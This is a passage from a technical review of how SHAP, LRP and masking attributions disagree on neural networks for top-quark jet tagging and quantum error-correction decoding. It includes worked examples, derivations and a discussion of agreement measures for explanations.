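For six of the seven methods, the explanations matched their physical reference best in the unstable region where the system switches between its two lobes, although forecast errors tended to be larger there. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the lobes, where small errors don't grow much, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. Even an $R^2$ of 0.9999 did not guarantee that the network had learned how the system responds to its inputs, and an exact attribution method would reproduce any wrong responses it had learned.

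## A particle-jet classifier whose SHAP and LRP rankings differ

In a network trained to recognize top quarks, SHAP ranked angles highest and LRP ranked momenta highest. Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2023), in *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, trace the difference to LRP's use of zero as its reference and propose a corrected score that agrees better with SHAP. Their diagnosis is probably mostly right, but the corrected score's closer agreement with SHAP is little evidence for it.

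### Top jets and the TopoDNN network

The classifier distinguishes between two kinds of jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced by proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Most jets come from light quarks or gluons and are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that produces them. The other kind comes from a top quark, which decays almost at once into lighter quarks. If the top quark was moving fast enough, all its decay products end up in a single jet, which tends to be heavier than a QCD jet and to have several dense cores.

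Khot and colleagues used a public set of two million simulated jets, half of each kind. All have a transverse momentum (the part perpendicular to the beam) between 550 and 650 GeV. Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues had compared many such classifiers on the same set in *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (2019).

The study's simplest network, TopoDNN, takes the 30 particles with the most transverse momentum in each jet. Its 90 inputs are each particle's transverse momentum $p_T$, angle $\phi$ around the beam, and pseudorapidity $\eta$, which measures the particle's angle to the beam. Particles are numbered from 0, so $\phi_1$ belongs to the second particle. If a jet has fewer than 30 particles, the remaining inputs are zero.

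Preprocessing moves the hardest particle (the one with the most transverse momentum) to the origin and rotates the jet until the second hardest lies on the negative $\phi$ axis. So $\phi_0$, $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ are zero for every jet, and $\phi_1$ is minus the distance between the two hardest particles. Preprocessing also divides all momenta by 1,700. The network has four hidden ReLU layers and a sigmoid output, and it classifies 91.6% of jets correctly.

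### Settings for masking, SHAP and LRP

Khot and colleagues compared SHAP and LRP against a masking test. They replaced one feature with its average over the dataset (or with zero, where that made more sense), ran the trained network on the altered jets and recorded how far the AUC fell. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen top jet scores higher than a randomly chosen QCD jet, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TopoDNN's AUC is 0.971. Masking uses the jets' true labels, which SHAP and LRP do not, but it gives only one number per feature for the whole dataset, so it cannot show which features matter for top jets specifically.

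For SHAP, the study used KernelSHAP with the average feature values as the reference and at least two samples per input, which is 180 for TopoDNN. Krell and colleagues needed about 22 per input to get stable values on their sea-temperature maps. If the actual number was close to the minimum, the attributions for single jets were noisy, and averaging absolute values does not cancel such noise. The top features would probably keep their ranks, but the order of the lower ones may be unreliable.

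For LRP they used the gamma rule and rescaled the relevances to add up to 1. Both choices could distort the ranking. The gamma rule is designed for positive inputs, but many of the angles are negative, and $\phi_1$ always is. Dividing by the sum produces the largest relevances for jets whose logit is close to zero, where the network's classification is least certain.

### Angles against momenta

SHAP and masking both ranked $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\eta_2$ among the most important features. All three have clearly different distributions in top and QCD jets and are at most weakly correlated with one another, so each can add separate information. The momentum of the hardest particle, $p_{T,0}$, separates the classes only modestly and ranked lower. SHAP ranked largely the same features highest for top jets and QCD jets.

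LRP gave the highest relevance to several transverse momenta for both classes of jet. Some of these momenta have nearly the same distribution in both classes. In their conference talk *Interpretability Inspires*, Roy, Khot and Neubauer (2023) compared $p_{T,2}$ with $\phi_1$ to illustrate the contrast.

The rankings may differ because of the inputs' averages. A transverse momentum is never negative, so its average is above zero. Preprocessing measures most of the angles relative to the hardest particle, so they can take either sign and tend to average closer to zero. LRP's attributions to the momenta therefore include a constant part that SHAP's leave out.

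That doesn't make the momenta unimportant to the network. For two light particles close together, the square of their combined mass is approximately

$$m^2 \approx p_{T,0}\; p_{T,1}\; \phi_1^2$$

in TopoDNN's coordinates. Mass is one of the best ways to recognize a top jet, and a network that estimates it has to use the momenta. Zero is also a meaningful value for a momentum here, since it is how the data represent a missing particle. Angles can still rank first under SHAP if they vary more from jet to jet.

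### Mean-behaviour and differential relevance

Khot and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let $f$ be the network's logit, $x$ a jet, and $x_{\setminus k}$ the same jet with feature $k$ replaced by its mean $\bar x_k$. They begin with a linear approximation:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_{\setminus k}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,(x_k - \bar x_k)$$

Conservation allows them to write both outputs as sums of relevances:

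$$f(x) = \sum_i r(x_i), \qquad f(x_{\setminus k}) = \sum_{i \neq k} r(x_i) + r(\bar x_k)$$

Substituting these into the approximation and cancelling the terms for all the other features leaves

$$r(x_k) \approx r(\bar x_k) + \delta r_k, \qquad \delta r_k = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})$$

So a feature's relevance has two parts. The mean-behaviour relevance $r(\bar x_k)$ is the relevance the feature would receive at its average value, and the differential relevance $\delta r_k$ is how much the logit changes because this jet's value differs from that average.

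Roy and colleagues describe computing the mean-behaviour relevances by setting all 90 features to their means at once and running LRP on the result. This average jet is neither a top jet nor a QCD jet, yet its relevances had much the same sizes and order as those for real jets. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because LRP could have produced a different ranking from an input that contains no information about how the two classes differ.

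For the corrected ranking, Khot and colleagues average the absolute value of $\delta r_k$ over many jets and call the result the mean absolute differential (MAD) relevance:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} \bigl|f(x^{(n)}) - f(x^{(n)}_{\setminus k})\bigr|$$

Many of the angles that SHAP and masking ranked highly also have a large MAD relevance, so ranking by MAD relevance gives an order closer to theirs than LRP's order is.

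The new ranking also depends on where the analyst puts the origin of the coordinates. Khot and colleagues also explained a Particle Flow Network, which processes each particle separately and then adds up the results. Its preprocessing measures angles from the centre of the jet. For top jets, the hardest particle's angle, $\phi_0$, had the highest MAD relevance of all the features. It scored low for QCD jets, where its values cluster tightly around the mean. TopoDNN's preprocessing measures angles from the hardest particle, so $\phi_0$ is zero for every jet and can't appear in any ranking.

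### What the approximation omits

The slope in the first equation turns out not to matter. Subtracting one conservation equation from the other gives $r(x_k) = r(\bar x_k) + \delta r_k$ directly, with no linear approximation. The real assumption is in the second conservation equation, which takes it for granted that masking feature $k$ leaves the relevance of every other feature unchanged. Without that assumption, conservation gives

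$$r_k(x) = r_k(x_{\setminus k}) + \delta r_k - \sum_{i \neq k} \bigl[r_i(x) - r_i(x_{\setminus k})\bigr]$$

and the derivation omits the last sum.

That sum can be nonzero even in a linear model. The LRP formula that Khot and colleagues print has no bias in the denominator. Under that convention, the classifier $0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 5$ at (11, 1) gave relevances of 1.83 and 0.67. Setting $x_1$ to its mean of 10 lowers the logit from 2.5 to 2, and the relevances become 1.43 and 0.57. The mean part plus the differential part is then 1.43 + 0.5 = 1.93, not 1.83. The missing 0.10 went to $x_2$, whose value never changed. (With the bias in the denominator, the equation is exact: 5.5 = 5 + 0.5.)

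The error here is small, but features in a deep network share hidden neurons, so changing one feature can switch a neuron off and remove the relevance of several others. Features can interact strongly in this problem. In the formula for the mass, for example, changing $\phi_1$ changes the effect of both momenta.

A purely linear reading would also miss symmetric effects. Positive and negative values of $\eta_2$ should be equally likely for both kinds of jet, so a network should respond mainly to the feature's distance from zero. If it does, the slope at the mean is close to zero, and the linear term is small even though SHAP and masking both rank the feature highly. MAD relevance avoids this problem because Khot and colleagues define it by the actual change in the output.

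### Why the better match is not confirmation

Calculating $\delta r_k$ takes two forward passes, one with the original jet and one with the masked jet. It uses no backward pass, propagation rule or value of $\gamma$, so the MAD ranking does not depend on LRP. In effect, MAD replaces LRP with a masking test, although Khot and colleagues describe it as a modification of LRP.

The MAD relevance ranking then has to resemble the other two rankings to some degree. MAD relevance and the AUC test with mean values use the same altered jets. They differ only in that MAD relevance measures how far each logit moves, while the AUC test measures how much the order of the jets changes.

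The link to SHAP is almost as close. With the average jet as the reference, $\delta r_k$ is the term in the Shapley formula for adding feature $k$ when all the others are present. Roy and colleagues call it "one of the leading terms" in the SHAP score. Its weight is $1/d$, or 1/90 for TopoDNN. No single subset has a larger weight, but the other subsets together make up 89/90 of the average. If each feature's effect on the output didn't depend on the other features, all the terms for a feature would be equal, and $\delta r_k$ would be its SHAP value.

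When features interact, $\delta r_k$ and SHAP can differ widely. Suppose two features have a mean of zero and the logit is $x_1x_2$. At (1, 1), masking either feature removes the whole product, so each has a differential relevance of 1, while SHAP gives each 0.5. If the logit is instead $x_1 + x_2$ with a ceiling of 1, either feature alone reaches the ceiling at (1, 1), so masking one changes nothing. Each then has a differential relevance of zero, while SHAP again gives each 0.5. The similarity between the MAD and SHAP rankings may therefore mean that such interactions are modest in TopoDNN, but it is not evidence about the quality of LRP.

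A better check would keep LRP and change only its reference, by centring the inputs and running LRP again with a rule suited to negative values. If the angles then ranked first, the reference would explain the conflict. If the momenta still ranked first, the propagation rule would be the more likely cause. It would also help to correlate each feature's SHAP values with its LRP relevances across jets. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) makes a similar comparison of three other attribution methods, with a separate correlation for each feature.

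A smaller example suggests that the mean part does not always explain the difference. Neubauer (2023), in *Explainable AI for Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, shows that SHAP and LRP also differ for a network with 16 hidden neurons that classifies iris flowers, and gives the same explanation. But that network's inputs are standardized, so a feature at its mean is zero and receives no relevance. There is no mean part to subtract, so the difference must come from something else, such as the propagation rule or interactions between features.

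### Jet momentum in the MB8S network

The second network, MB8S, works with summaries of the jet instead of single particles. Most of its inputs are N-subjettiness variables, which measure how widely the particles spread around $n$ chosen axes:

$$\tau_n^{(\beta)} = \frac{1}{p_{T,J}} \sum_i p_{T,i}\, \min\bigl\{\Delta R_{1i}^{\beta}, \dots, \Delta R_{ni}^{\beta}\bigr\}$$

Here $p_{T,J}$ is the transverse momentum of the whole jet, $\Delta R_{ki}$ is the distance from particle $i$ to axis $k$, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how much distant particles count. A jet with three dense cores has a small $\tau_3$ but a larger $\tau_2$. MB8S uses 20 of these variables, with $n$ from 1 to 7, and the jet's momentum and mass, both divided by 1,000.

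For QCD jets, LRP gave a very large relevance to the jet's momentum. Khot and colleagues regard this as a warning sign, because the momentum has almost the same distribution in both classes and is nearly uncorrelated with the other inputs. The MAD ranking for QCD jets, which they consider more appropriate, removes the anomaly.

The choice of reference value explains this case well. Every jet has a momentum between 550 and 650 GeV, so the scaled input always lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and acts much like an additional bias. If its mean is 0.6, it never differs from the mean by more than 0.05. For a network that responded linearly to momentum, LRP-0 would multiply the weight by at least 0.55 and SHAP by at most 0.05, so the relevance would be at least 11 times the size of the SHAP value for every jet.

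Roy and Neubauer (2022), in *Interpretability of an Interaction Network for identifying H → bb̄ jets*, report a similar case. Their network identifies jets from Higgs bosons, and LRP-gamma assigned high relevance to a label for each particle's track quality, although the label has almost the same distribution in both classes.

A feature with the same distribution in every class can still affect a network's predictions. The angle between a top quark's decay products shrinks as its momentum grows, so a network might need the momentum to determine whether an angle is large. The momentum would then affect many predictions without separating the classes by itself. Khot and colleagues give a similar reason for including it in MB8S, saying that it provides a scale for the other variables. Conversely, a network may not use a feature that separates the classes very well, because another input carries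 the same information. Only tests on the network can show how it uses a feature, since a histogram of the feature describes just the data.

Khot and colleagues also retrained their networks with fewer inputs. The last column gives the number of QCD jets for each one that the network wrongly accepts, at a threshold that accepts 30% of top jets:

| Network and inputs | AUC | Accuracy | QCD jets per false alarm |
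|---|---|---|---|
| TopoDNN, all inputs | 0.971 | 91.6% | 278 |
| TopoDNN without $p_{T,0}$ | 0.970 | 91.4% | 267 |
| MB8S, all inputs | 0.980 | 92.8% | 796 |
| MB8S without jet momentum | 0.980 | 92.8% | 775 |
| MB8S with only $\tau_n^{(1)}$, mass and momentum | 0.976 | 92.1% | 516 |

A new network trained without the jet's momentum, or without the hardest particle's momentum in TopoDNN, can do nearly as well as the original. This shows that these features are dispensable, but not that the original networks ignored them. In TopoDNN, the other particles' momenta substitute for the missing one because the jet's total momentum is nearly fixed, so the more the hardest particle has, the less the others have.

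### Strongly correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs is a bigger problem in MB8S than in TopoDNN. The variables $\tau_1^{(2)}$ and $\tau_2^{(2)}$ are almost perfectly correlated with $\tau_1^{(1)}$ and $\tau_2^{(1)}$. Masking ranked both $\tau^{(2)}$ variables above the jet's mass, although the mass differs greatly between the classes and SHAP ranked it higher. Khot and colleagues cite an earlier study of this type of network, *Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2018), which found that adding mass to the inputs improves performance significantly.

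An example with two identical features shows how rankings can go wrong. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value $x$, which has a mean of zero and separates the classes on its own with an AUC of 0.9. The following three networks give the same output for every input in the data. The SHAP column is in units of the average size of $x$.

| Network | Mean absolute SHAP | AUC with $x_1$ masked | AUC with $x_2$ masked |
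|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 10, 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second network, masking either feature halves the output but keeps the jets in the same order, so both features appear worthless. In the third, masking $x_1$ leaves $-9x$ and reverses the order of every pair of jets. Masking $x_2$ leaves $10x$ and doesn't change the AUC, although SHAP gives the two features nearly equal importance. LRP-0 gives the same averages as SHAP in all three networks because the means are zero. Agreement between SHAP and LRP would therefore not help decide whether $x_2$ carries information of its own.

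Weights as extreme as 10 and −9 are unlikely, but these networks perform equally well on the data, so little in training favors one over another. Khot and colleagues similarly conclude that the trained MB8S network does depend on the correlated variables, but that the variables' high ranks do not measure independent contributions to the classification.

The version retrained with only the $\tau_n^{(1)}$ variables, mass and momentum supports part of this. Its most important features under both SHAP and masking were $\tau_1^{(1)}$, $\tau_2^{(1)}$ and the mass, whose correlations with one another are at most 0.4. Its AUC is only 0.004 lower than the original's, and Khot and colleagues call the two networks' performance nearly equivalent and infer that the omitted variables add only marginally. At the strict threshold, however, the smaller network lets through one QCD jet in 516 instead of one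 in 796, or 54% more, which is a substantial loss for a physicist searching for rare top jets. The AUC barely reflects this loss because it averages over all thresholds, so a ranking based on the AUC could also undervalue features that matter mainly for the clearest top jets.

Roy and Neubauer's Higgs network shows more clearly that a network can rely heavily on features it could do without. Two features that describe the relative momentum and energy of secondary vertices (the points where short-lived particles decay) had very low LRP relevance, yet masking either one caused a very large drop in AUC. Both have a correlation of about 0.85 with a third feature, which received high relevance from LRP-gamma. Roy and Neubauer attribute the low scores to the gamma rule, which shifts relevance towards positive weights. A network retrained without the two features, the track-quality label and 14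 others that had almost no effect on the AUC reached an AUC of 99.00%, compared with 99.02% for the original.

SHAP rankings can be hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, even without comparing them to LRP. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) applies KernelSHAP to small networks that separate quark jets from gluon jets. Quark jets are typically narrower and contain fewer particles. But in a network with four inputs, a narrow width pushed the prediction towards gluon, and a measure of energy correlation ranked first, above the number of particles. In another network, with more correlated inputs, the number of particles ranked first and the energy measure's effect reversed direction. With three nearly uncorrelated inputs, the ranking matched what physicists expect.

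The paper treats the odd results as artefacts of KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent. That is plausible, since the assumption creates jets with combinations of width and particle number that never occur. But the two rankings also come from different networks, trained on different inputs. The first network may respond to width in the unexpected direction once the number of particles is fixed. If so, SHAP's attribution is correct, and the expected direction holds in the data but not in the network. Slightly changing the width of real jets while holding the other inputs fixed would show which explanation is right.

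## A quantum error-correction decoder with binary inputs

When every input is 0 or 1, much of the difference between SHAP and LRP lies in the credit they give to a 0. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) applied both methods to networks that correct errors in a quantum computer, and preferred SHAP because its explanations were clearer. The design of the error-correction circuit shows which inputs ought to matter together, which provides a standard for judging the explanations. But the evidence against LRP is weak, and some of the noise they found probably comes from one choice of LRP rule.

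### Syndrome bits and flag bits

Qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer, are easily disturbed. The Steane code protects one logical qubit by spreading it over seven physical ones. Repeated parity checks, three of type X and three of type Z, show whether errors have occurred without revealing the stored information. The decoder uses the results, called syndrome bits, to predict whether the logical qubit has flipped.

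A hook error is a single fault during a check that spreads to two physical qubits. For example, a fault halfway through the first X check can flip qubits 3 and 4. Only the second Z check detects this, and it would give the same result if only qubit 5 had flipped. A decoder that used the syndrome alone would therefore flip qubit 5, and flipping qubits 3, 4 and 5 together flips the logical qubit. To catch such faults, each check has an extra qubit that produces a flag bit. If the first X flag and the second Z syndrome bit are both 1, the decoder should correct qubits 3 and 4 instead.

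The two bits together mean something that neither means alone. A network that corrects every single fault must combine them, so a good explanation should show them acting as a pair. This is only a partial standard, because it doesn't specify how large any attribution should be or rule out other important pairs. Bit flips have three such flag-syndrome pairs, but the paper's formulas for them do not fully agree with its look-up table, so the pair in this example is the safest one to judge by.

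### A correlation matrix as a global summary

A bar chart of mean absolute attributions cannot show pairs. Bödeker and colleagues instead calculate the attributions of all bits for many inputs and correlate them:

$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_n\bigl(\phi_i(x^{(n)}),\, \phi_j(x^{(n)})\bigr)$$

A high $C_{ij}$ means that bits $i$ and $j$ tend to receive high attributions for the same inputs.

If four independent bits each equal 1 in 10% of inputs, the functions $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$ have identical bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values, which are 0.018 for every bit. Their SHAP correlation matrices differ, since the SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.69 under the first function and zero under the second.

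The correlation matrix doesn't change when one bit's attributions are all shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant, so it is well suited to comparing SHAP with LRP. It does change if the scaling factor varies between inputs. If LRP starts from the network's output, all the relevances for an input grow with that output, which pushes the correlations up. If LRP starts from 1 and conserves relevance, an increase in one bit's relevance must be offset by a decrease elsewhere, which pushes the correlations down. Bödeker and colleagues mention both conventions.

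### DeepSHAP against exact Shapley values

Their SHAP values come from DeepSHAP, a fast approximation that passes differences from a reference back through the network. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepSHAP's estimates as biased. In *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), Wang, Wang and Inouye measured the error on two special network designs trained on a yeast dataset with eight features. DeepSHAP's estimates differed from the exact values by an average of 0.31 for one design and 0.52 for the other, compared with about 0.01 for KernelSHAP.

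Bödeker and colleagues therefore tested DeepSHAP on a small dense network. Its 12 inputs were three Z syndrome bits and three X flag bits from each of two rounds of checks. They calculated exact and approximate Shapley values for 14,000 inputs, using 1,000 training samples to set the reference, and compared the two correlation matrices. The overall patterns were similar, but DeepSHAP seemed to assign more credit to the hook-error pairs.

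A single neuron can produce the same bias. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. With a mean of 0.1 for each bit as the reference, the attributions are:

| Input | Exact SHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.05, −0.05 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.05, 0.05 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When only one bit is 1, the neuron is off for both the input and the reference, so DeepSHAP has no difference to pass back, whereas exact SHAP gives the two bits small attributions of opposite sign. If the bits are independent, their attributions have a correlation of 0.69 under exact SHAP and 1 under DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP therefore exaggerates a real link between the bits. The trained network is more complicated, but this effect may well be part of the reason for the difference.

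The check supports using DeepSHAP to find the pairs in this dense network. It is weaker evidence about single explanations, since two methods can have the same correlation matrix while their attributions differ in size. It also doesn't cover the recurrent networks that provide the paper's main results. Unlike the dense network, those networks contain gates that multiply computed quantities.

The exact values also have a problem, because Bödeker and colleagues replaced each missing bit with its average, which gave the network fractional bits that never appeared in its training data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that the correct procedure for nonlinear models is to use many real inputs as references and average the resulting attributions. This would have taken little computation here, because twelve bits have only 4,096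 possible combinations. Combining bits from two inputs always gives another of these combinations, so a table of the network's 4,096 outputs is enough to calculate every exact value.

### LRP on the dense decoder

For the LRP test, Bödeker and colleagues trained a dense network with the same 12 inputs on 90,000 samples and kept another 10,000 for validation. After 173 passes through the training data, the network corrected every possible single fault in two rounds, so it must have learned to use the hook-error pairs. They calculated LRP relevances for 10,000 samples, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the hidden layers and a special rule for the input layer.

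In the example Bödeker and colleagues plot, the first X flag and the second Z syndrome bit are both 1. These two bits received the most relevance, as they should, but neighbouring bits that had not flipped also received some, and the background was fairly high across all the inputs. The correlation matrix showed the hook-error pairs but little else that was easy to interpret. Bödeker and colleagues call the maps noisy and not very satisfying as explanations. They report that LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and the rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ were not particularly better, but do not show those results.

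The researchers compare single explanations from two different networks. The LRP map comes from the dense network, while the SHAP map comes from a recurrent network with different inputs, so some of the difference in clarity could come from the networks. The researchers had already calculated DeepSHAP values for a dense network, so a fairer comparison would have taken little extra work.

The two global matrices are easier to compare, since both come from dense decoders with the same inputs. Bödeker and colleagues plot the difference between exact SHAP and DeepSHAP, but not between SHAP and LRP. They also don't numerically score how clearly each method separates the hook-error pairs from the rest, so the comparison rests mostly on how the plots look.

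The dense architecture may also have put LRP at a disadvantage. Montavon and colleagues warn that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, and they advise using few such layers. Newer decoders may use transformers, for which LRP needs further rules. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (2026) lists transformers among the common building blocks, along with recurrent and graph networks. *Neural Decoders for Universal Quantum Algorithms* (2025) reads a decoder's attention weights directly instead of using SHAP or LRP, and leaves more principled methods to future work.

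### Credit for a bit that did not flip

Bödeker and colleagues used a special rule for the input layer because LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon give no relevance to an input of zero. They call this an obvious sign of bias. In a decoder, a 0 is a measurement result, so if a flag is 1 but every syndrome bit is 0, the zeros are evidence that no harmful error reached the data. When no bit flips, LRP-0 gives every input zero relevance, whatever the network's output.

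For a linear term with weight 1 and a bit whose mean is 0.1, SHAP gives the bit 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9 when it flips and 1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.1 when it does not. LRP-0, with the bias in the denominator, gives 1 and 0 in the same two cases. The SHAP value of −0.1 is negative because the bit sometimes flips, so the output without a flip is slightly below average.

These small values, from inputs in which the bit did not flip, make up half of the bar's length. The bit flips in 10% of inputs, which contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the mean absolute SHAP value. The other 90% contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for LRP-0.

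This need not change a global ranking much. For a bit with mean $p$ and weight $w$, the mean absolute SHAP value is $2p(1-p)|w|$ and the mean absolute relevance is $p|w|$. Their ratio is $2(1-p)$, which is 1.98 for a mean of 0.01 and 1.8 for a mean of 0.1. If all the bits are rare, the two methods rank them in nearly the same order, at least in a linear model. The methods differ much more on common bits. A bit with a mean of 0.9 scores $0.18|w|$ under SHAP and $0.9|w|$ under LRP-0.

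SHAP also gives no credit to inputs of zero if its reference is a single input of all zeros. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier with an all-black reference and found that black pixels got little credit, even where they seemed important to the picture. With 1,000 random training images as references, dark pixels got much more credit. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that any constant reference makes inputs equal to it look unimportant.

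### How the input-layer rule handles zeros

The special rule is designed for inputs that lie between a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$. It gives input $i$ the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^{+} - h\,w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} \bigl(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l\,w_{i'j}^{+} - h\,w_{i'j}^{-}\bigr)}\, R_j$$

where $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. (The paper prints these two definitions the wrong way round. Its map gives the most relevance to the flipped bits, so the error is probably only in the text.)

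For bits, $l$ is 0 and $h$ is 1. A positive weight then counts only if the bit is 1, and a negative weight counts only if the bit is 0. An unflipped bit can therefore receive relevance, but only for failing to lower a neuron's activation. The table compares the numerator of this rule with SHAP and LRP-0 for a single linear term and a mean of 0.1:

| Weight and bit | SHAP | LRP-0 | Numerator of the input-layer rule |
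|---|---|---|---|
| 1, flipped | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, not flipped | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, flipped | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, not flipped | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule only partly solves the problem. An unflipped bit still gets no attribution when its weight is 1, and it gets ten times its SHAP value when its weight is −1. The second error occurs because the rule compares the bit with a flipped bit, which is rare, while SHAP compares it with the bit's average value.

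This could account for much of the background in the LRP map. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5(x_3 + \dots + x_{12})$, and only the first two bits are flipped. SHAP gives 0.9 to each flipped bit and 0.05 to each of the others, a ratio of 18 to 1. The input-layer rule gives 0.29 and 0.14, a ratio of 2 to 1, and the ten unflipped bits together get 71% of the relevance. LRP-0 gives 1 to each flipped bit and 0 to the others, so its map has no background.

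The input-layer rule can't be the whole explanation, since Bödeker and colleagues were also dissatisfied with LRP-0. If they used LRP-0 in the input layer too, it gave no relevance to unflipped bits, so its maps must have been unsatisfactory for another reason. Subtracting each bit's mean before training would have been a useful further test. An unflipped bit would then be −0.1 instead of 0, and LRP-0 could give it relevance without treating a flip as the normal case.

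### Correlated bits and combined bits

Two bits can have correlated attributions even if the network never combines them. If a network only adds up its weighted inputs, each SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so the correlation between two bits' attributions equals the correlation between the bits themselves, apart from the sign. Hook errors set a flag and a syndrome bit at the same time, so those bits are correlated in the data. A high value in the matrix is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned the pair. The same objection applies when Bödeker and colleagues infer from correlated attributions for X and Z syndrome bits that the network had also learned about errors that affect both.

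The best evidence comes from following a recurrent network through training. At first, the correlations rose for both the hook-error pairs and the other flag-syndrome pairs. The correlations for the other pairs then fell, while those for the hook-error pairs levelled off above 0.25. This happened at about the time the network became able to correct any single fault, around the 27th to 30th pass through the training data. In a purely additive network, changing the weights could not change the size of these correlations, so the divergence suggests that the network had started to combine the bits.

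The matrix is less convincing for diagnosing faults in a network. A network trained to predict both bit flips and phase flips performed worse than separate networks. In the attributions for its bit-flip output, Bödeker and colleagues found high correlations between bits that signal phase flips, and concluded that the network was mixing up the two tasks. The poor performance makes this plausible, but correlations ignore the size of the attributions, so bits with negligible influence could produce the same pattern. The mean absolute attributions of those bits would show whether their influence was large enough to matter.

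A more direct test for a combination is the SHAP interaction value, which Bödeker and colleagues suggest for future work. With two features, it is half of

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

With marginal SHAP, this expression is zero for any additive function, however strongly the bits are correlated. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), with the same reference as before, it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.8.

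*Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021) uses interaction values to separate features that work together from features that carry the same information. In its test function, one feature had an effect only in combination with a second, and a third was an exact copy of the second. The method gave the second and third features a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, and it gave the first feature a synergy of 1 with each of them. A correlation matrix can give high values to both synergistic and redundant pairs. For the decoder, the distinction would show whether the network uses a flag to reinterpret a syndrome bit or treats the two as separate signs of an error.

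## How often attribution methods disagree, and when disagreement is informative

Data scientists who use several attribution methods accept that the values will differ, but they expect the methods to identify the same features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, and 21 had often encountered disagreement, by which they meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs.

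Methods that measure from different references can disagree on ranks and signs as well as values. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. But both explanations can be correct. Suppose a linear model adds 1 to the refusal score for each past bankruptcy, the applicant has had one, and the background data consist of refused applicants, who average two. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives bankruptcy a relevance of 1, and SHAP gives it 1 × (1 − 2) = −1.

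The interviewees were right that the values aren't comparable, but one reason they gave, that SHAP values sum to the probability of the predicted class, was wrong. SHAP values sum to the output minus the base value, which is why they added up to only 0.424 when the two-feature classifier output a probability of 0.924.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' criteria into six measures, which rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features in explanation $A$. Top-k agreement, which the paper calls feature agreement, is the share of features that two such lists have in common:

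$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Three stricter measures also divide by $k$ but count only some of the shared features. Rank agreement counts those with the same rank in both explanations, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with both.

The other two measures cover all the features, or any set that the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. For $d$ features without ties, with ranks $r_i$ and $s_i$ in the two explanations, it is

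$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d\,(d^2-1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ shows how far the measures can diverge. For one input, SHAP and LRP-0 give these attributions, with ranks in brackets:

| Feature | Value | Mean | SHAP | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 11 | −5 (1) | 6 (1) |
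| $x_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 (2) | 4 (3) |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 (3) | 3 (4) |
| $x_4$ | 5 | 3 | 2 (4) | 5 (2) |
| $x_5$ | 1 | 0 | 1 (5) | 1 (5) |

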